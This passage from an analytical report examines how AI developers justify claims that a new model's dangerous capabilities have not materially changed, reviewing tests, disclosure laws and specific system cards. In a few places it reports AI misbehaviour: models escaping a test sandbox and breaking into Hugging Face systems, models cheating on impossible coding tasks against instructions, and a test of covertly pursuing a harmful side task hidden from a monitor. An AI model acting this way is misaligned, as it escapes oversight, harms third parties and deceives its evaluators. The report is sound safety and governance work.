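The researchers tried this on models they had changed themselves. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compression and watermarking (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written). It detected the mildest compression much less often. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

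Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. If all 31 had been running faithful copies, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged only one or two by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so outsiders could afford to run one every week.

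However, two models can give different outputs and still be equally capable. K1 and K2 would almost certainly fail this test, because eight months of training changes how a model words its answers. A developer can change a model's style without making it any better at hacking, and even the compressed copies described in earlier sections may give different answers with the same overall score.

Passing the test doesn't establish equal capability either. If the prompts are passages from Wikipedia, a new hacking skill may hardly affect the answers. Even for the kinds of change the researchers tried, the test has 77.4% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, so a pass raises a 50% probability that nothing has changed to only 81%.

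The meaning of "equal" depends on how the test measures similarity. If the test recorded whether each answer is correct instead of counting matching tokens, it would compare the models' accuracy, and two very different models that solved the same share of tasks could pass.

Model Equality Testing is most useful for signaling that an old score may need rechecking. If the answers served under the name K2 changed in October without an announcement, a reader would have good reason to ask the developer whether September's score still applied. But she would need to have saved answers from September, since outsiders can't collect them later.

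### Which internal models the rules cover

Most legal duties begin when a developer releases a model, but California's SB 53 is a partial exception. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the largest developers must assess the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another schedule they propose. The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

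These summaries are confidential, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* notes, so the state might learn about the hacking branch while the public did not. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that the current rules leave open what developers must disclose about internal models, and that there is no standard way to report on them. A company could therefore describe the risks from its internal models in general without listing the models, and even the state might not learn about the branch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, proposes a common standard for the internal-use reports that three sets of rules now require.

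Another California law, AB 2013, makes developers publish a summary of their training data and update it after a substantial modification, which can include fine-tuning. The updated summaries could reveal some silent updates. But Mondaq's *California's AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect* explains that systems available only within a company and its affiliates are exempt.

Anthropic's policy is more specific about internal models. Its Risk Reports must cover internally deployed models that the company judges to pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

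This rule leaves out several kinds of model. An internal model does not qualify merely because its main advance is in biological weapons, although a released one would be covered. Better hacking skills qualify a model only if Anthropic judges that they also make misalignment or automated research significantly riskier. A checkpoint from an abandoned run may never count as "deployed".

A model can cause harm without being in regular use. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, several models escaped from an isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. In August, OpenAI asked California to add explicit legal duties to monitor models during training and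 during evaluations such as this one.

### What could fill the gap

#### Logs, compute accounts and lineage

The developer needs a log of every substantial training run as well as a complete log of tests, so that whole runs are not missing from the record. The training log would list each run's dates, starting checkpoint, computing power used, reason for stopping and any dangerous-capability tests. A reader could then see, for example, that the developer had trained a branch on software vulnerabilities but never fully evaluated it.

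Records of compute use could help an auditor check whether the log is complete. Suppose the developer of K2 had 10,000 chips for 240 days, or 2.4 million chip-days. If the listed runs, smaller experiments and customers' requests account for 2.2 million, the auditor should ask how the other 200,000 chip-days were used, since they would be enough to run 2,500 chips for 80 days.

This works better for large runs than for small ones. Fine-tuning often uses less than 1% as much compute as the original training. If K1 took a million chip-days to train, such a branch would use at most 10,000, or 0.4% of the developer's total, which could easily be lost in rounding.

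The developer also needs to declare which checkpoint each released model came from and what changes it made afterwards. It could store a fingerprint of each checkpoint, a short code calculated from the weights, so that an auditor could check whether the tested and released files were the same. Fingerprints can't reveal a checkpoint that the developer left out of the record, so the auditor would still need the compute accounts.

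#### Access for outside evaluators

Evaluators can look for missing models themselves if the developer lets them. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds some internal measurements and fine-tuning, and white-box access gives full access to the model's internal workings. Charnock and colleagues class access to earlier checkpoints and helpful-only versions as black-box, so a developer could let evaluators test July's checkpoint without giving them its weights.

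The terms of an assessment matter as much as whether it covers a whole company or a single release. METR's pilot with four companies covered each company as a whole, which is the right approach for finding unreleased models. But METR let participants leave silently at any point before they approved the use of their information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its internal model looked dangerous, readers would not know. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

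Two later reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report show how access can affect what reviewers find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report when they wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They could assess the report's reasoning but had little chance of finding a model it omitted. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

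The evaluators also had extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR proposes in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that developers work with it to publish more evidence of this kind about their internal AI development.

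#### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a training run that no evaluator has heard of. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against covered employees who disclose information about catastrophic risks, and requires an anonymous way to report those risks. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. Anthropic promises to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who could notice if an important model was missing.

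This protection is useful, but it depends on somebody recognising the danger. If nobody tested the hacking branch, the engineers who trained it may think of it only as a product that was too slow. An incomplete test log also probably would not count by itself as information about a catastrophic risk.

### The developers' case for secrecy

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that much can remain hidden even when a developer cooperates. Anthropic gave METR access to sensitive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

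Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

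A serious argument for hiding training methods is that publishing a technique that doubles the rate of progress could do more harm than leaving readers uncertain. Anthropic's policy allows redactions to protect public safety and privacy and to comply with the law. Giving evaluators access is also a security risk, because an evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it, and even limited internal measurements can reveal a model's size or design.

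The argument is much weaker for the basic facts needed to support a claim that capabilities have not changed. The developer of K2 could disclose that it had trained a separate branch from June to August, that the branch exceeded the 40% limit, and that nobody outside the company had used it. These facts would not tell a competitor how to build such a branch. If even the dates were sensitive, the developer could give them to a regulator or an auditor.

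For more sensitive evidence, Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a record of what they open. METR's agreement with Anthropic also let METR disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers could at least see where they had to rely on METR's judgement.

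Developers run too many small experiments to evaluate each one fully, so they can also object to the work involved. But a log entry takes far less work than an evaluation, and the developer can set a rule in advance for which checkpoints need testing as well. For example, it could run the light cyber test on every branch that staff use for real work or that has had extra training in a dangerous skill. In the invented record, this rule would have covered the branch from June.

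## Published claims of no material change, examined

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released models whose safety case relied partly on tests of another model. These releases differ considerably, even within one company, in which baseline the developer used, which capabilities it compared, how large a change its tests could have missed, and when the conclusion stops being valid.

### Claude Opus 4.1

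Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, about three months after Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), Opus 4.1 met neither of the criteria that would have required a new comprehensive assessment (fourfold effective compute or six months of improvements). The release dates support the claim about time, but Anthropic gave no estimate of effective compute, so readers cannot check the claim about compute.

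Anthropic ran some tests anyway. All of them were automated, and it skipped expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model), studies with human participants, one of its two suites of AI research tests, and new tests by government partners. These are some of the results:

| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Number of tasks | Largest rise not excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
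| Hacking challenges (Cybench) | 16 solved | 18 solved | 35 | 25 points |
| Hard software problems (SWE-bench) | 16.6 solved | 18.4 solved | 42 | 22 points |
| Creative biology | 0.47 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | none published | 12 points |
| Virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | none published | unknown |
| Virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | none published | unknown |
| Reinforcement learning on text | 0.625 | 0.425 | none published | unknown |

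The last column is the one-sided 95% upper bound if we treat the two models' results as independent. The software figure is probably too high, because Anthropic averaged several runs. The biology figure assumes that ±0.09 marks a 95% interval. If it is a standard error, the bound is 22 points.

Pairing the models' results by challenge would reduce these bounds, but Anthropic didn't publish which challenges each model solved. Even in the most favourable case, where Opus 4.1 solved all 16 hacking challenges that Opus 4 solved and two more, the upper bound would be about 17 points. The tests could therefore have missed a change much larger than the five- or ten-point margins used in earlier examples.

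The scoring rule could also have hidden an improvement in hacking. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts passes this test 96% of the time, and one that succeeds in 50% nearly always passes, so a model could become five times as reliable with almost no change in its score.

Anthropic attributed the drops in some scores to expected fluctuations. That may be right, but if a drop from 0.625 to 0.425 is an ordinary fluctuation, then fluctuation could easily hide an equally large real rise on the same test. Anthropic's threshold on the software problems was 50%, or 21 of the 42. Opus 4 was 4.4 problems short and Opus 4.1 was 2.6 short, so a release that Anthropic called incremental closed about two-fifths of the gap.

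Anthropic corrected mistakes in its older figures, which helps the comparison. One test measured how often models cheat on impossible coding tasks after being told not to. The earlier card reported 5% for Opus 4, but the correct figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%, which would have looked like a large deterioration from 5%.

Skipping a full evaluation was still reasonable, because the update was small and recent, and Anthropic kept the stricter ASL-3 safeguards it already used for Opus 4. But the claim of no notable change rests mainly on what Anthropic knew about the training, which readers can't check. The tests mostly show that the model hadn't improved dramatically.

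### Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic made a different argument for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. It concluded that the model "does not advance the capability frontier" beyond Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that had undergone its full suite of evaluations, including expert red-teaming and studies with human participants. If Mythos Preview's risks are acceptable and Opus 4.8 is no more capable in any way that matters, the risks from Opus 4.8's capabilities should be acceptable too. This argument holds even if Opus 4.8 is much weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore ran only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons.

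This kind of claim can be easier to establish than equivalence, because even an imprecise test can show that one model is far below another. The table gives some of the results, with safeguards off for the hacking tests:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software vulnerabilities, 1,507 tasks | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Working exploits for the Firefox browser, 250 attempts | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |
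| Virology questions with images | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.574 |
| Anthropic's capability index, on 11 tests | 154.1 | 155.5 | 158.3 |

The evidence on hacking is strong. On the vulnerability tasks, even an unpaired comparison puts Opus 4.8 at least two points below Mythos Preview, and the gap on Firefox is very large. The capability index usually combines 25 tests, but Anthropic used 11 for this release. It recalculated the older models' scores on the same 11, so the comparison is fair, though it covers fewer skills than usual.

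#### The higher scores

Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the automated biology tests. One measured whether a model could design DNA fragments that get past the screening used by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview, and says it doesn't rely on this test for threshold decisions.

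If the script was wrong, the result gives no evidence that Opus 4.8 is either more or less capable. Anthropic could have settled the matter by regrading Mythos Preview's answers. It chose to put the effort into tests for novel weapons because it already applies safeguards against the non-novel weapons this test covers.

The other test asks a model to predict how well RNA sequences will function, and then to design better ones. Each model made eight attempts:

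| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Prediction, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |

Anthropic had previously reported the first and last of these measures. It added the middle one for this release, arguing that only the best sequences matter in practice because those are the ones people would make. This is a good reason, but Anthropic chose the measure after seeing that the old one favoured Opus 4.8. The design score, on which Mythos Preview was ahead, is more convincing because Anthropic was already using it.

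Opus 4.8 also scored higher on one of nine more general life sciences tests, tied on another and scored lower on seven. If the two models were equally capable and the tests independent, Opus 4.8 would win at most one of the eight untied tests only about 3.5% of the time. The biology results together suggest that Opus 4.8 is weaker overall. They don't establish that it is weaker in every skill, which the argument depends on if a single skill could be the bottleneck for an attacker. The evidence on chemical weapons is thinner, since Anthropic did no dedicated red-teaming and relied on the biology tests and one organic chemistry test.

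#### The critics' case

Critics of the card have objected that Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, shortly before it released Opus 4.8. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make such weapons, and now covers models that can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. The critics say the new threshold is higher, so a model below it might still be above the old one. Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

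The critics are right that substituting for a specialist is harder than helping a team, but they leave out that the damage requirement became easier to meet. The old threshold required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the new one requires damage comparable to it or worse. More importantly, Anthropic had assessed Mythos Preview under the old wording, so if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview, it is below the old threshold as well. The objection therefore depends on whether the comparison between the models is sound, much more than on the change in wording.

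Another complaint is that Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as only "somewhat more capable" than Opus 4.7 at hacking. This complaint has some merit, because working Firefox exploits rose from 3 to 22 in 250 attempts. But the increase doesn't contradict the claim about the frontier, which uses Mythos Preview as the baseline. The choice of baseline matters a lot here, because Opus 4.8 shows a large improvement over Opus 4.7 and none over Mythos Preview.

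Critics who say that Anthropic ran no new evaluations are wrong. It ran five automated tests on biological risks alone.

#### What the ceiling leaves out

An upper bound on a model's capabilities doesn't limit who can use it. Opus 4.8 went on general release and Mythos Preview did not, so Anthropic also had to consider the risks that Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. It judged that neither risk made a significant difference, which is more plausible because Opus 4.7 was already on general release.

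A conclusion that relies on another model's assessment also becomes outdated when that assessment does. In May, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misaligned actions as "very low", as it had for Mythos Preview. In August it raised its estimate to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain, as Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub. This revision did not require a change to Opus 4.8's weights.

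### Gemini Robotics ER 2 and GPT-5.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the card for a model that helps robots understand their surroundings, leaves readers to infer most of the claim. Google DeepMind made the model by training Gemini 3.5 Flash further on tasks that involve physical space. It refers readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses, and says its earlier risk analysis for Gemini Robotics 1.5 remains relevant.

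The card contains no scores for dangerous capabilities and no statement that these capabilities are unchanged. Google DeepMind reports that the new model complies with its content policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but compliance is a propensity rather than a capability. Training on physical tasks probably does little to improve a model's knowledge of viruses. It might do more to improve skills such as coordinating several tools, which the card lists among the model's strengths and which could help with hacking.

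Google may have assessed whether the model's capabilities had changed materially and kept the assessment private, but the card alone doesn't give readers enough information to determine whether they had. Google could have improved the card with a few sentences that named the last fully evaluated checkpoint and described how it compared the new model with that checkpoint.

OpenAI made a clearer claim about GPT-5.5 Pro, which has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but uses extra computing power to work on a problem several times in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran its full set of safety evaluations on GPT-5.5. ConductAtlas, a website with questions and answers about the card, reports that OpenAI generally treats these results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI tests GPT-5.5 Pro separately where it judges that the parallel setting could materially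 affect the risks or the safeguards needed.

A model whose weights haven't changed can still perform better, although it has no new knowledge. Parallel attempts help a lot if the model can check which one succeeded, as it often can in hacking, where a program either breaks into the system or doesn't. They help less with a laboratory plan that nobody can check without doing the experiment.

OpenAI's rule is sensible if the company applies it cautiously. But OpenAI has to judge whether the extra computing power matters before it has tested the Pro version, so it could miss an unexpected effect. It could check for this with little effort by running both settings on the same small set of tasks in each area.

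Developers can also weaken a comparison by changing the baseline from one test to the next. Zvi makes this complaint about Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, which compares the model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others. In his view, Google always chose the baseline that made Argon look better, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users. A developer that wanted to show no change in a dangerous capability could similarly compare its new model with whichever older model scored highest on each test.

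### Claude Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic has used the ceiling argument repeatedly since Opus 4.8. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it concluded that the model "does not advance our capability frontier". In *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses*, Zvi accepted the argument but thought the biology tests were too noisy to be informative. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 roughly as capable as its strongest models, but Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's estimated score on the company's index was 162.1, against 161 for Claude Fable 5. The difference is small, but the score is above the ceiling, so the argument needs a margin.

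Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September, six days after Claude Opus 5.5. On the index, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12, a gap of about one month of progress at Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5.5 as less capable than Opus 5.5 "on most of our tests" and concludes that because Opus 5.5 didn't reach the higher thresholds, Sonnet 5.5 doesn't either.

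*Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cheaper model beat the flagship on a test of coding with tools. One such result doesn't refute the claim, because the word "most" allows for exceptions. But coding matters for both hacking and automated research, so Anthropic should explain the result as it explained the exceptions for Opus 4.8.

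Sonnet 5.5 differed greatly from its predecessor, Sonnet 5. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, where Sonnet 5 scored 10.3%. Anthropic judged its hacking skills comparable to those of Opus 5 and added cyber safeguards like those on its most capable models, which it had not done for any earlier Sonnet. Anthropic used the comparison with Opus 5 cautiously, because it responded to the similarity by making protection stricter.

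#### A second ceiling for biology

Anthropic was less cautious with biology. It gave Sonnet 5.5 the safeguards it had used for Opus 5, which are narrower than those on Opus 5.5. This is justified only if Sonnet 5.5 is no more dangerous than Opus 5, not merely weaker than Opus 5.5. Anthropic estimates that Sonnet 5.5's ability to help develop new weapons is "similar to or below" that of Opus 5.

Another passage on the same page makes this hard to accept without the underlying scores. Anthropic places Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, "below" Opus 5 in this area and "well below" Sonnet 5.5. Taken literally, this puts Sonnet 5.5 ahead of Opus 5. The wording may only be loose, but the choice of safeguards depends on which of these two models is more capable in this area.

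The Haiku 5.5 results have two other familiar problems. The model beat both Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on part of the RNA test, which had also produced an exception for Opus 4.8, and Anthropic again pointed to the model's difficulty in designing new sequences. After two exceptions, Anthropic should decide before the next release how much the prediction score counts. Haiku 5.5 also succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5, in a test of whether models could secretly carry out a harmful side task with their reasoning hidden from a monitor. But Haiku 5.5 often declined to try, so the gap partly reflects willingness rather than skill.

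#### How good the ceiling is

The argument can be no stronger than the evaluation of Opus 5.5. That evaluation went beyond automated tests and included the biology exercise with human participants described earlier. METR (2026) also tested the model for ten business days on five tasks. METR focused on whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research and didn't try to verify Anthropic's thresholds, so its work doesn't independently support the claims about biology.

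The case for Opus 5.5 rested partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 on chemical and biological risks, and that its skill at AI research was at or slightly above that model's level. Mythos 5.1 had already made modest gains over its predecessors. Fresh tests at each step make this safer than a chain of comparisons alone, but Anthropic should also compare each new ceiling with a fixed older model.

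### What a sound claim should contain

A developer could answer most of the questions in these cases with a page or two of facts. A sound claim of no material change should contain:

1. The baseline and the later model or checkpoint, with their dates.
2. The full evaluation behind the baseline, and what it concluded.
3. A test for every dangerous capability that the claim covers.
4. The margin for each test, the reason for it, and the date when the developer fixed it.
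5. The test setup for both models, with a baseline re-run if anything changed, and any sign that the later model recognised tests more often.
6. The number of tasks and attempts, the paired results, and the upper bound on any increase.
7. Results that point the other way, the reasons for discounting them, and whether the developer had chosen those reasons in advance.
8. The checkpoints and training runs since the baseline that nobody tested.
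9. A verdict for each capability.
10. The conditions under which the claim lapses.

The table marks which entries each developer supplied. For GPT-5.5 Pro it covers OpenAI's general rule about proxies, and for Sonnet 5.5 it covers Anthropic's public summary.

| Entry | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.8 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models compared | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
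| 2. Baseline evaluation | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3. Test for each capability | partly | partly | no | partly | partly |
| 4. Margin | partly | no | no | no | no |
| 5. Setup | partly | yes | no | partly | no |
| 6. Sample sizes and bounds | partly | partly | no | no | no |
| 7. Contrary results | partly | yes | no | no | no |
| 8. Untested checkpoints | no | no | no | no | no |
| 9. Verdict | yes | yes | no | partly | yes |
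| 10. Expiry | yes | partly | no | no | partly |

The Opus 4.1 claim gets partial credit for a margin because Anthropic's policy set limits on compute and time, but not on test scores. The six-month time limit also gave the claim an expiry date. Anthropic's later claims last at most until the next Risk Report covers the model, but the company doesn't list the events that would end them sooner.

#### Three verdicts

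The verdict for each capability follows from the margin and the 90% confidence interval for the increase:

| Verdict | Lower end of the interval | Upper end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| No material change shown | anywhere | below the margin |
| Change shown | above zero | at or above the margin |
| Undetermined | at or below zero | at or above the margin |

With a five-point margin, K2's overall result is undetermined, but its 11-point gain at finding vulnerabilities is a demonstrated change. Opus 4.1's hacking result is undetermined for any margin up to 25 points. On the vulnerability tasks, Opus 4.8 shows no material increase over Mythos Preview.

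Developers have an incentive to avoid the undetermined verdict, because it commits them to more tests or a full evaluation. But without that verdict, they have to describe a weak test as evidence of no change, or a harmless update as dangerous.

#### When the claim lapses

An expiry condition should include both a date and a list of events. The date can come from the safety buffer. Under the same assumptions as the earlier buffer example (an unchanged setup and a rise of at most two points a month), September's score of 33% would support a claim that K2 is safely below the dangerous level for seven months, until April.

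The claim should lapse earlier if the developer trains K2 further, gives it new tools or a larger computing budget, or finds a better way to bring out its capabilities. It should also lapse if somebody revises January's judgement about K1, or if an incident reveals a capability that the tests missed. The developer would need to repeat the comparison or run a full evaluation before relying on January's result again.
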